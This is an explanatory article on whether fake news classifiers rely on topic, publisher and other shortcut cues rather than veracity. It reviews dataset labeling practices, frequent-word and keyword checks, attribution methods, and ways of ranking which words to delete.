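# Do fake news classifiers learn topics instead of truth? Testing them by removing frequent words

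## How a classifier can tell fake news from real news without judging truth

A fake news classifier is a computer model that predicts from the text of a news item whether the item is fake or real. Researchers train it on a corpus, a collection of texts already labeled fake or real, and then measure its accuracy, the share of its predictions that match the labels on texts kept out of training. Research on these models grew quickly after the 2016 United States presidential election, and the scores soon became very high. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, points to many studies reporting accuracy above 99% on public corpora.

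Those figures are surprising because judging a claim usually takes evidence from outside the text. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) sorts detection methods into those that compare claims with outside knowledge, those that track how a story spreads, and those that examine how it is written. A model that receives only the article cannot use the first two methods. Yet it separates fake from real news almost perfectly, so something in the wording must predict the label, and it may be only the story's topic. In a deletion test, researchers check this by removing a chosen set of words, often very frequent ones, and measuring performance again. How to interpret the result depends on how the corpus was labeled.

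### Where the labels come from

Checking a single article takes time and expertise, and nobody can do it a million times. Corpus builders therefore economise, in three main ways.

The easiest way to label articles is by publisher. The dataset's builder sorts outlets into reliable and unreliable and gives every article its outlet's label. For example, *This Just In* (Horne and Adalı, 2017) uses 75 real political stories from outlets such as the BBC and the Wall Street Journal and 75 fake ones from sites such as Infowars and Ending the Fed. Because the label describes the outlet, it may be wrong for a given article. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) cites a Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable and closely resembled what the BBC published that day, but it counts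 as unreliable because the Daily Mail does. Labeling by publisher also means that anything that identifies the outlet predicts the label, as does any subject that one group of outlets covers more than the other. In the widely used ISOT corpus, for instance, every real article comes from a single newswire.

Other dataset builders rely on fact-checkers, who judge individual claims or articles. For the corpus that Potthast and colleagues used, five BuzzFeed journalists checked the output of nine political publishers over seven weekdays in September 2016. Even with this careful checking, the publisher is still a strong clue to the label. Of the 299 articles in the fake class, 97% came from hyperpartisan outlets, and none of the 826 mainstream articles was rated "mostly false".

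Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and their choices favour some subjects. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model on the headlines of FakeNewsNet, a corpus built from fact-checking sites. The words that most strongly predicted the label "unreliable" included "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Some fact-checkers concentrate on celebrity gossip, and the corpus reflects their choices. The model reached about 78% accuracy from headlines alone, while a far larger model that was also given the articles reached 81%. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar link between subject and label in TruthSeeker2023, a corpus of tweets. Nearly all of its tweets that mention politicians are labelled "false", and only those mentioning Trump have more varied labels.

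Social media datasets are often labelled by event. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, describe how dataset builders take a newsworthy story, often from a fact-checking site such as Snopes, search for posts containing its keywords, and keep the influential ones. In many corpora every post then receives the story's verdict, which is how the name "Paul Walker" came to predict "true" in one of them. This method can also mislabel posts. One corpus labels as false a tweet that links to a genuine Reuters photograph related to the MH17 air disaster, because the tweet shared keywords with a claim about a fabricated image. Annotators judge each post separately for some corpora, such as PHEME, but five events supplied 96% of the posts in the sample that Wu and Hooi studied, so a few names can still help a classifier predict many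 of the labels.

### Four kinds of cue in one article

Here is a short invented news item:

> EASTMERE (Coastal Wire) — Senator Dana Whitlock secretly ordered hospitals to hide deaths from the measles vaccine, and the media will NEVER tell you! The vaccine killed 312 residents of Eastmere last month, out of a population of 240. Photo: Coastal Wire.

"Senator", "Whitlock", "hospitals", "measles" and "vaccine" are topical words. They show what the item is about, and a truthful report on the same subject would contain them too. A topic can give some indication of whether a story is false for a while, if most of the stories circulating about it happen to be false, but it becomes less reliable as the news changes.

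The dateline and the photo credit are part of publisher style, the wording and formatting that reveal which outlet produced the text. They would predict the label perfectly in a corpus where Coastal Wire appeared in only one class.

The capitals, the exclamation mark, the appeal to "you" and the use of function words such as "the" and "of" are all part of general writing style, which any outlet might adopt. Horne and Adalı found that fake articles in their samples were shorter and more repetitive than real ones, with longer titles that contained fewer very common words and more proper nouns. Such style separates kinds of publication better than it separates true from false. Potthast and colleagues set aside the mainstream press and tried to use style to find the fake articles among hyperpartisan ones. On publishers absent from training, accuracy was 0.55, lower than the 0.61 they would have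 got by calling every article real.

The only clear veracity cue in the item is its arithmetic. A town of 240 people cannot lose 312 residents in a month, and this contradiction counts against the story regardless of who published it or what it is about.

Most false stories contain no such clue. Without the two numbers, a reader would need hospital records or a witness to settle whether Whitlock gave the order. Thibault and colleagues asked eight experts to go through claims from 29 datasets and say whether anyone could assess them as written. All eight judged that at least half were impossible to assess without a search for evidence. Some claims are too vague ("The senator said the earth is flat" does not identify the senator), while others lack a fact that a search could supply. Longer texts were easier to assess in the same study because they include more context. The same words can also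 be true at one time and false at another. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win a Wimbledon title, which was true until July 2019 and has been false since.

A more basic doubt is whether falsehood affects language at all. Grieve and Woodfield (2023), in *The Language of Fake News*, point out that a journalist who repeats a source's error in good faith writes just as they would if the source were right. When a writer deceives deliberately, the style may differ because the purpose does. Grieve and Woodfield compared the honest and the fabricated articles of Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter, and found the honest ones denser in information and written with more conviction. The comparison holds author and newspaper constant, which large corpora rarely do, and is good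 evidence that Blair's lies differed in style from his honest reporting. But it gives no reason to expect the same signal in a corpus that mixes lies with honest mistakes. Baissa, Fuoli and Grieve (2025), in *Veracity and register in fake news analysis*, propose treating fact-checkers' labels as a rough guide to the author's intent rather than an absolute measure of truth.

### From words to a score

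A classifier takes numbers as input. The simplest way to turn a text into numbers is a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. "Whitlock accused the hospital" and "the hospital accused Whitlock" therefore have identical counts.

TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, refines the counts so that rare words weigh more than common ones. Suppose a word occurs tf times in an article, and df of the N training articles contain it. In Verma's version its value is

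$$(1 + \ln \mathrm{tf}) \times \left(\ln \frac{1+N}{1+\mathrm{df}} + 1\right),$$

after which a rescaling step stops long articles from counting for more than short ones. With 10,000 training articles, a single "measles" found in 99 of them gets about 5.6 before rescaling, and a single "said" found in 7,999 of them gets about 1.2. Topical words therefore start with an advantage.

Cleaning the text can matter as much as the formula. Verma's procedure replaces everything except letters and apostrophes with spaces. In the Eastmere story, this would remove the numbers 312 and 240, the only clue to whether the story is true, before training began.

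A linear classifier multiplies each word's value $x_t$ by a weight $w_t$ and adds up the results with a constant $b$:

$$z = b + \sum_t w_t x_t.$$

If fake is the positive class, a positive weight pushes the article towards "fake" and a negative one towards "real". Logistic regression, a common linear model, turns the total, $z$, into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training sets the weights so that the predictions fit the labels. Because each word has one weight, it is easy to list the words with the largest weights, which is how Zhou and colleagues found the celebrities.

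A transformer, such as BERT or its smaller relative DistilBERT, is a neural network that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Developers first train it on a large body of general text and then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled articles. It can represent who accused whom, and it retains some information about the world from the general text, but it has no single weight for "measles" that a researcher could look up. Fine-tuning still rewards only agreement with the labels, so greater capacity doesn't guarantee that the model uses veracity cues.

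Researchers report the results in a few standard measures, here with fake as the class to detect:

- Accuracy is the share of all articles that the model labels correctly.
- Precision is the share of articles flagged as fake that really carry the label "fake".
- Recall is the share of articles labelled fake that the model flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, and runs from 0 to 1.
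- ROC-AUC is the probability that a random fake article gets a higher "fake" score than a random real one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

All five measure agreement with the labels. If the label describes a publisher, so does the score.

### Shortcuts, and a warning from another task

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard description of this kind of failure. A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on ordinary benchmarks but fails when the conditions change. The word can also mean the feature the rule relies on. In the paper's toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy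 falls to chance when the shapes move to other positions, because it learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined four features that misinformation classifiers might use as shortcuts: sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how predictable the text is to a language model). They arranged the data so that a feature was paired with the labels differently in training and test. When that feature was topic, the accuracy of DeBERTa, another transformer, fell on 12 of 16 datasets compared with training on a random sample of the same size. It held steady on two and rose on two, so the risk varies considerably between datasets.

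The clearest precedent comes from natural language inference, where a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should give almost no information about the answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, a leading dataset, where always choosing the most common answer gets 34.3%. On the two test sets of another dataset, MultiNLI, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, where the same baseline gets about 35%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using "nobody" or "never" when they needed a contradiction. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reported that models of this kind clearly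 beat the most-common-answer baseline on six of ten datasets.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such giveaways in sentences written by language models too. Careful dataset builders can avoid them, and some now run the half-input check routinely. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, the hypothesis alone gave scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

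The same thing happened in automated fact-checking, which is much closer to fake news detection. FEVER is a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims without the evidence and reached 61.7% accuracy, against a baseline of 33.3%. To test whether world knowledge explained this, they took a different model and replaced its pretrained word representations, which carry such knowledge, with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of the success had another cause. They also found that phrases such as "did not" were strongly tied to refuted claims. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021) found the reverse on two political datasets, where models most often did best when given only the evidence.

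The parallel with fake news classifiers is limited. An inference problem has two parts, and a researcher can hide one of them. A news article is harder to divide because the words that name its subject are also part of its claims.

### Why equal scores cannot separate two rules

If every fake article in a corpus were about vaccines and every real one about trade, a classifier could label every article correctly by calling the vaccine articles fake. Its answers would match those of a classifier that checked every claim perfectly, so the two would have the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1, as well as the same score on any other measure computed from those answers.

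The argument also holds for real corpora, where subject and label don't always match. The accuracies of two rules can differ by no more than the share of articles on which the rules disagree. If subject matches label in 970 of 1,000 test articles, the topic rule scores 97%, and so does a truth-checker that makes 30 mistakes. A larger test set from the same corpus would only measure that figure more precisely, because the new articles would have the same link between subject and label. Geirhos and colleagues make this point about a network that classifies pictures of stars and moons. As long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures, nobody can tell whether the network uses shape, location or the number of white pixels.

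Verma formalizes the problem for publishers, using $y$ for the label and $s$ for the traces a publisher leaves on a text. The mutual information $I(s;y)$ measures how much knowing $s$ reduces uncertainty about $y$. It is far larger in a corpus that takes its two classes from separate publishers than in the news a deployed classifier would face. Nothing in training favors the content that bears on truth, so if the publisher's traces are easier to extract, the model will use them, and adding more data of the same kind does not help.

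None of this shows that a particular model relied on the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcut opportunities in the data from the rule a model learns from the available features. A model may well combine topical words, style and some veracity cues in a single score. The opportunities are easier to check than the rule, and researchers can check them before training a large model.

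## Checking whether frequent words alone predict the label

The easiest way to look for a shortcut is to keep only a few common words from each text and see how well a simple model still predicts the labels. A list of words like "president" and "vaccine" cannot state a claim or give evidence for one, so if those words predict the label, any model trained on the corpus could learn to use them as a shortcut. Hypothesis-only models in natural language inference work on the same principle.

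### Forty words per dataset

Thibault and colleagues ran this check on 34 datasets: 26 of claims, which run to one or two sentences, and eight of longer texts such as news articles. They took four steps with each dataset:

1. Remove the stop words, the very common and mostly grammatical words such as "the" and "of".
2. Find the 40 most frequent words among those that remain, and describe every text by these words alone.
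3. Train a random forest to predict "true" or "false" from the 40 words.
4. Compare its macro F1 with the score of random guessing.

A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "vaccine" occurs in the text. Thibault and colleagues allowed up to 20 questions in a row, so the forest could use combinations, such as "biden" without "vaccine". It did not use word order or any word outside the forty. In a corpus of health politics, "senator", "hospitals" and "vaccine" from the invented Eastmere story might be among the forty words, but "Whitlock" and the two numbers almost certainly would not.

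Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "true" and the F1 for "false", so the more common label can't dominate the score. Guessing at random in proportion to the label frequencies scores about 0.5, with some chance variation in small datasets. Suppose a share $p$ of the claims is true and a guesser answers "true" with probability $p$. About a share $p$ of the "true" answers will be correct, and about a share $p$ of the true claims will be labeled "true", so precision, recall and F1 for that label are all about $p$. For "false" they are about $1-p$, so the two F1 scores average about 0.5 whatever $p$ is.

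Thibault and colleagues flagged six claim datasets and six datasets of longer texts, with these scores in percent:

| Dataset | Texts | Macro F1 from 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| IFND | claims | 82.2 |
| MM-COVID | claims | 77.1 |
| TruthSeeker2023 | claims | 66.8 |
| Twitter16 | claims | 66.4 |
| Twitter15 | claims | 62.2 |
| CoAID | claims | 60.9 |
| BanFakeNews | longer texts | 91.8 |
| ISOT | longer texts | 91.8 |
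| TI-CNN | longer texts | 89.1 |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | longer texts | 72.2 |
| Celebrity | longer texts | 64.0 |
| CT-FAN | longer texts | 62.2 |

Deciding which datasets to flag is a matter of judgment. An earlier version of the paper flagged only four claim datasets, and the later version also flagged CoAID and Twitter15, although their scores had not changed.

The counts of politicians' names in TruthSeeker2023 show where such a score comes from. "Biden" occurs in 44 true tweets and 10,620 false ones, and "Harris" in no true tweets and 2,584 false ones. Only "Trump" is mixed, with 6,229 true and 3,651 false. The dataset's builders began with about 1,400 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, searched Twitter for their keywords, and gave each tweet they found the label of the claim it matched. The dataset has about 180,000 tweets, or well over a hundred per claim on average,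 so a few false claims about Harris could account for every tweet that names her. The forest's overall score is much lower than these counts suggest because most tweets mention none of the three.

Some of the predictive words have little to do with topic. In IFND, a collection of Indian news claims, "fact" occurs in 17 true items and 9,367 false ones, and "viral" in 59 true and 2,812 false. The false items came from the fact-checking columns of sites such as Alt News and Boomlive, and the true ones from ordinary news outlets, so "fact" probably comes from the phrase "fact check". A classifier could do well on IFND by recognising that a fact-checker wrote the text. Thibault and colleagues also gave the claims to GPT-4, now an old model, without training it on the dataset. Its F1 was 42.0% on its own and 56.5% with web search, far below the forest's 82.2%. The forest was trained on IFND's labels,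 so it could learn that "fact" usually marks a false item there, which GPT-4 could not learn from knowledge about India.

Six of the eight datasets of longer texts failed, compared with six of the 26 datasets of claims. Length is probably part of the reason, because a one-sentence claim may contain none of the forty words, and the forest must then give it the same answer as every other such claim. Labeling also matters. Five of the six longer-text datasets that failed take their labels from the source. Of the two that passed, FA-KES (51.5%) has articles labeled by crowdworkers. For FakeNewsAMT (45.7%), crowdworkers wrote the fake stories on assigned topics, which leaves less room for the classes to differ in subject.

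### What a pass means

LIAR, a collection of politicians' statements checked by PolitiFact, and FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, both passed. Their macro F1 scores were 39.5% and 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The forests almost certainly answered "true" nearly every time, because a forest that always did so would get exactly these scores. If a share $p$ of the claims is true, that forest would have a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$ for "true", and an F1 of 0 for "false", so its macro F1 would be $p/(1+p)$. In LIAR, 65.2% of the claims labelled either true or false are true, which gives 39.5%. In FEVER the share is 70.4%, which gives 41.3%.

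A low macro F1 is only weak evidence that the dataset is clean. If a word raised the chance that a claim was false from 35% to 45%, the random forest would still label the claim "true", and the macro F1 would not show the difference. ROC-AUC could, because it depends on how the model ranks the claims. Removing stop words can also hide a shortcut. Common stop-word lists contain "not", so this check can discard "did not", which Schuster and colleagues found predicts the label in FEVER, before the forest is trained.

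Thibault and colleagues give no keyword result for PHEME, so it neither passed nor failed that test. However, classifiers trained on PHEME lose accuracy on unseen events.

A second experiment by the same group shows how much the forty-word check can miss. They trained a random forest only on the time of each item, using the date or, for tweets, the first three digits of the identification number, which encode when the tweet appeared. On Twitter16, the three digits gave a macro F1 of 95.9%, against 66.4% for the forty words. On Twitter15, they gave 85.6%, against 62.2%. Rumors, a dataset of stories from the fact-checking site Snopes, passed the keyword check at 45.6% but reached 74.2% from dates alone. A text classifier usually doesn't receive the date, but it does receive the names of people and places in the news that week, which can carry much of the same information. Most of these names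 are too rare to be among the forty words.

Rare names can strongly affect a classifier. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to tell the two kinds of review apart. With the names in just 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% to 54.3% when the "negative" actor replaced the original one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "positive" actor. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name. Even when a name appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy dropped by 4 points. The reviews were excerpts of about two sentences, where a name stands out more than it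 would in a news article, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a check limited to the forty most frequent words would miss a word that appears in only one text out of a thousand.

A failed check can also understate the problem. The forty words gave 91.8% on ISOT, but Verma's classifier reached an F1 of 1.000 using only the subject field and no text.

### Keeping 30% of an article

A longer list of words gets closer to the performance of a full model. Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, set out to detect fake news from as little text as possible. They chose keywords by meaning instead of frequency. BERT represented the whole article, and each word in it, as a list of numbers, and the words most similar to the article came first. To avoid near-duplicates, each new keyword $w$ had to maximise

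$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sim}(w, d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{v \in R}\,\mathrm{sim}(w, v),$$

where $d$ is the article, $R$ is the set of keywords already chosen and sim is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned XLNet, a transformer, on the keywords alone.

The two test datasets were ReCOVery, which contains coronavirus stories from early 2020, and Fake_And_Real_News, which contains articles from around the 2016 election. With the full text, accuracy was 95.6% on ReCOVery and 97.6% on Fake_And_Real_News. Using only keywords that made up 30% of the text preserved about 99% of that accuracy on ReCOVery and more than 96% on Fake_And_Real_News. The ReCOVery test set has only 184 articles, so the 1% loss is about two articles.

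Cao and colleagues interpret this as a gain in efficiency, arguing that keyword extraction filters out irrelevant words, which saves computation and helps where the full text is unavailable. The saving is real when predicting these labels, but "irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the label, and the labels are based largely on who published the article. ReCOVery uses 60 publishers, chosen from about 2,000 for their very high or very low credibility. The fake half of Fake_And_Real_News comes from a collection released during the election campaign, and the real half from outlets such as the New York Times, Bloomberg and the Guardian. The result therefore also supports the interpretation that a classifier needs little more than an article's topic and publisher to do well on these benchmarks.

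The keyword result alone can't show which of the two readings is right, because thirty percent of a typical ReCOVery article is about 300 words, enough to preserve a good part of the story. Keywords from the Eastmere item might well include "ordered", "hide" and "deaths" as well as "vaccine". Cao and colleagues' results with smaller inputs are stronger evidence. When they kept only named entities (people, places and organisations), about a tenth of the text, accuracy was still 86.8% on ReCOVery and 90.1% on Fake_And_Real_News, even though a list of names contains no claims that could be true or false. The author field alone gave 77.0% on ReCOVery, compared with 65.2% for answering "real" every time. All the ReCOVery articles concern the coronavirus, so the broad topic can't separate the classes, but narrower subjects and traces of the publisher still can.

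### The words a trained model weighs most

A forest can score 82% on IFND using only forty words, but a transformer trained on the same claims may not rely on those words.

Attribution estimates how much each word contributed to a trained model's predictions. In logistic regression, the simplest method is to sort the words by their weights. Models without one weight per word need an indirect method such as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the model's output for one article among its words according to how much each contributed. It estimates these contributions by altering the input and recording how the output changes.

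In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers compared the two methods on NELA-GT-2019, which contains 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources. Each article carries its source's reliability label. They trained a logistic regression on a balanced sample of 13,000 articles, using 30,000 words and short phrases. They kept the function words to see how each method would handle them.

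The 50 features with the largest weights included several outlet names. The Russian news agency TASS ranked third, "ap" seventh and "natural news" ninth, with "breitbart", "cnsnews", "msnbc", "cnn" and "rt" further down. The features also included topical words, such as "vaccine" and "schiff", and at least one possible sign of publisher style, the British spelling "centre". The main advantage of attribution over a frequency list is that it finds words like these, most of which would not be among the forty most frequent, without anyone having to suspect them beforehand.

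A separate experiment confirmed that the source mattered. When Bašić and colleagues let no source appear in both the training and test sets, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 83.8% to 74.5%, and that of DistilBERT fell from 91.3% to 75.4%.

Applying SHAP to the same logistic regression produced a very different ranking from the one by weight. The only outlet name in SHAP's top 50 was "tass", in 30th place. Of the 32 features that were in SHAP's top 50 but not in the top 50 by weight, 20 were function words or combinations of them, including "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP may be unsuitable for text.

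Part of the disagreement has a simpler explanation. They ranked words by the average size of their SHAP values over all articles, and this average measures something different from a weight. For a linear model with words treated as independent, the SHAP value of word $t$ in one article is

$$w_t\,(x_t - \bar{x}_t),$$

where $w_t$ is its weight, $x_t$ its value in the article and $\bar{x}_t$ its average value in the corpus. Take an outlet name with a weight of 6 that appears in 1% of articles with a value of 0.1. It shifts the score by about 0.6 where it appears and hardly at all elsewhere, so its average is about 0.012. A function word with a weight of only 0.5, whose value typically lies 0.05 from its own average, comes to 0.025 and ranks higher. The weights show what a word does when it is present, and the average shows how much it moves predictions across the corpus. A researcher looking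 for rare giveaways needs the first.

The same word was the top contributor towards "reliable" in one article and towards "unreliable" in another, which Bašić and colleagues call impossible. The formula also explains this, because a word counts towards one label when an article uses it more than average and towards the other when the article uses it less. Their examples from DistilBERT are harder to explain. In a report on a figure skating championship, "skating" counted towards "unreliable" in the title and towards "reliable" in the first sentence.

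Other attribution methods have done better in tests with a known answer. Eshuijs and colleagues planted names in the film reviews and checked whether each method scored the planted name higher than a random one. LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered copies of a text, distinguished the two well. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input to the real one, did worse. The best results came from a new method that traces the contributions of individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Disabling the heads it identified cut the loss from misleading names from 30 points to 6. This is stronger evidence than a ranking because it measures the effect of changing the model.

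Attribution also works best when the shortcut is a single word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) notes that methods that score single words may not be enough to find more complex artifacts. Numeric ratings in reviews are a mild example, since "3" means nothing without the rest of the rating. Sentence length or punctuation habits would be even harder to see in a list of words.

Even a correct ranking doesn't explain why a word has a large weight. "Moscow" had one of the 50 largest weights in the NELA-GT-2019 model, but it may mark stories about Russia or come from the datelines of TASS reports. A weight also doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on the word, because related features carry overlapping information. For example, "cnsnews" and "cnsnews com" ranked 23rd and 24th. If "tass" were removed from the articles, a newly trained model could put more weight on "moscow" and lose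 very little accuracy.

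## Choosing which words to delete

The effect of deleting the most frequent words depends on whether stop words have already been removed. In any English corpus, the most frequent words are function words such as "the", "of" and "to", so deleting them removes part of the style and leaves nearly all of the subject matter. If a researcher removes these stop words first, as Thibault and colleagues did, the most frequent words left are mostly topic words, names and reporting verbs such as "said". Deleting those instead removes much of the topic and leaves most of the style.

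### Function words and topical words

The boundary between the two tests depends on the stop-word list, and nobody designed those lists for this purpose. Stanford NLP's *Dropping common terms* describes the usual method, which is to sort words by total count and take the most frequent ones, often filtering them by hand. Dickinson (2026), in *Stop Removing Stopwords*, traces the practice to early search systems, which dropped common words partly to save storage. The three lists Dickinson compares contain 198, 318 and 326 words.

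A raw frequency list can also include topical words. *Localization of Fake News Detection via Multitask Transfer Learning* (Cruz, Tan and Cheng, 2019) counts the words in 1,603 real and 1,603 fake articles in Filipino. The 15 most frequent words in each class were mostly the same, and many were particles or reporting words such as "daw" ("reportedly"). But both lists also included "Duterte", then president of the Philippines.

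Researchers in authorship attribution, who try to identify who wrote a text, also need to separate style from topic. *Authorship Attribution Using Text Distortion* (Stamatatos, 2017) keeps the k most frequent words of English and replaces every letter of the other words with an asterisk, leaving punctuation in place. (Here k is the number of words kept, while K in a deletion test is the number deleted.) With k = 100, a sample sentence about General Motors keeps words like "the", "than" and "could", but nothing that shows what it is about. With k = 1,000, "car" and "market" are visible again.

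Stamatatos trained authorship classifiers on Guardian articles about one subject and tested them on articles about others. With short character sequences as features, masking topical words raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1%. In a corpus of Reuters business news, where each of ten authors wrote about the same subjects throughout, masking lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 78.2%. Leaving more words unmasked (a larger k) reduced accuracy on the Guardian articles but generally increased it on the Reuters articles. The topical words helped only when the link between author and subject also held in the test data.

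Stamatatos notes that earlier researchers masked frequent words when they wanted to group texts by subject. Deleting the words at the top of a raw frequency list has the same effect, so a classifier that relies on topic may lose almost nothing. However, function words are not completely separate from topic. Stamatatos cites a finding that their use varies with it. For example, articles about a female politician will contain more uses of "she" and "her".

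### Two headlines, three lists

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 fake and 1,000 real headlines of 12 words each, or 12,000 words per class. Here is one invented headline from each class:

- Fake: "Minister said Whitlock hid the deaths of children to sell a vaccine"
- Real: "Minister said the port of Eastmere needs a trade deal to survive"

Here are the counts for ten of the words. We assume no other word would make the top four on any of the lists below.

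| Word | Count in fake | Count in real | Total | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 700 | 740 | 1,440 | −1.1 |
| to | 400 | 380 | 780 | 0.7 |
| of | 320 | 340 | 660 | −0.8 |
| a | 310 | 290 | 600 | 0.8 |
| said | 150 | 170 | 320 | −1.1 |
| vaccine | 180 | 20 | 200 | 9.4 |
| trade | 10 | 150 | 160 | −8.3 |
| minister | 60 | 70 | 130 | −0.9 |
| Whitlock | 58 | 2 | 60 | 4.7 |
| port | 3 | 47 | 50 | −4.6 |

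The last column measures how strongly a word is associated with the label. For a word that occurs $f$ times in the fake headlines and $r$ times in the real ones, with $n$ words in each class,

$$z = \frac{\ln\frac{f}{n-f} - \ln\frac{r}{n-r}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{f}+\frac{1}{r}}}.$$

The numerator is the log-odds ratio, which is positive for words that fake headlines use more. The denominator estimates the ratio's uncertainty, which is large for rare words. Without the denominator, "Whitlock" would rank first and "vaccine" would fall behind "port" and "trade". Subtracting one count from the other would instead favor common words, placing "the", with a difference of 40, just behind "port", with 44. The score is a simplified form of the one in *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), which also adds small prior counts so that the ratio stays finite when a count is zero.

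Deleting the top four words from three different lists leaves these texts:

| Words deleted | Share of all text | Fake headline | Real headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| By total count: the, to, of, a | 14.5% | Minister said Whitlock hid deaths children sell vaccine | Minister said port Eastmere needs trade deal survive |
| By total count after stop-word removal: said, vaccine, trade, minister | 3.4% | Whitlock hid the deaths of children to sell a | the port of Eastmere needs a deal to survive |
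| By size of z: vaccine, trade, Whitlock, port | 2.0% | Minister said hid the deaths of children to sell a | Minister said the of Eastmere needs a deal to survive |

Deleting the function words leaves both subjects obvious. When the most frequent content words are deleted instead, two of the four deletions are "said" and "minister", which barely help to separate the classes, while "Whitlock" and "port" remain. Ranking by z removes all four strong clues, but "deaths" and "deal" remain as weaker clues to the subject.

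### What each ranking tests

Each way of ranking words answers a different question.

| Ranking | What comes first | Question the deletion answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | Function words | Does accuracy depend on this part of the style? |
| Total count after stop-word removal | Common subjects, names, reporting verbs | Does it depend on the corpus's main subjects? |
| Document frequency | Words found in the most articles | Does it depend on widely shared vocabulary? |
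| Frequency within one class | The usual words of fake (or real) articles | Does it depend on that class's common vocabulary? |
| Log-odds or chi-squared | Words that one class uses more than the other | Does it depend on the best single-word clues of any kind? |
| Model weight | Words with the largest weights in a trained model | Does it depend on that model's strongest clues? |
| Topic-model words | Words that tend to occur together | Does it depend on a particular theme? |
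| Named entities | People, places, organizations | Does it depend on who and where? |
| Hand-made list | Words the researcher suspects | Does it depend on this suspected shortcut? |

Total count and document frequency can rank words differently. In Stamatatos's Reuters corpus, "crowns" occurs 168 times in 43 articles, while "Prague" occurs 133 times in 74. In the Guardian corpus, "Libya" occurs 21 times but in only two articles, so deleting it could hardly affect overall accuracy. Document frequency better indicates how many predictions a deletion can affect, but neither count measures whether a word helps to predict the label. Stanford NLP's *Frequency-based feature selection* (2008) gives the days of the week as an example of words that are frequent in newswire text but don't help to identify the class. That depends on the corpus. In ISOT, where only the real articles come from a newswire,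 weekday names are among the words with the largest weights in Verma's model.

Words found in only one class can reveal an unexpected topic. Cruz and colleagues also listed the 15 most frequent words that occurred only in fake articles. They describe these as names and neutral words, and take the list as a sign that word choice doesn't mark an article as fake. But at least eight relate to sport, including "Volleyball", "rebounds", "Mayweather" and "torneo" ("tournament"). A classifier could use those words to recognize sports stories, which would help if sports stories were more common among the fake articles than the real ones.

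Association scores such as z and chi-squared (which compares a word's counts with those expected if it had no link to the label) find the most predictive words, whatever makes them predictive. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) used the score from *Fightin’ Words* on a classifier that guesses the native language of people writing in English on Reddit. Nearly all the top words were geographical, such as "sweden" and "stockholm" for Swedish speakers. But the German list included "also", which may be a trace of German, where the word means "so". A list for fake news could likewise include the few words that do bear on truth. If deleting the whole list lowers accuracy, that shows only that the classifier used predictive words. To test whether the classifier relies on topic, a researcher has to delete only the topical words on the list.

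Model weights have the same drawback and describe only one trained model. Measuring each word's effect directly doesn't settle which set of words to delete, either. Dickinson deleted about 18,500 words one at a time from Supreme Court opinions and retrained a classifier after each deletion. When the classifier predicted a decision's ideological direction, 78 of the deletions raised F1 by more than the measurement noise. Their individual gains summed to 0.107, but deleting all 78 words together gained only 0.008, because many of them affected the same opinions. Frequency and other word statistics predicted a word's effect poorly.

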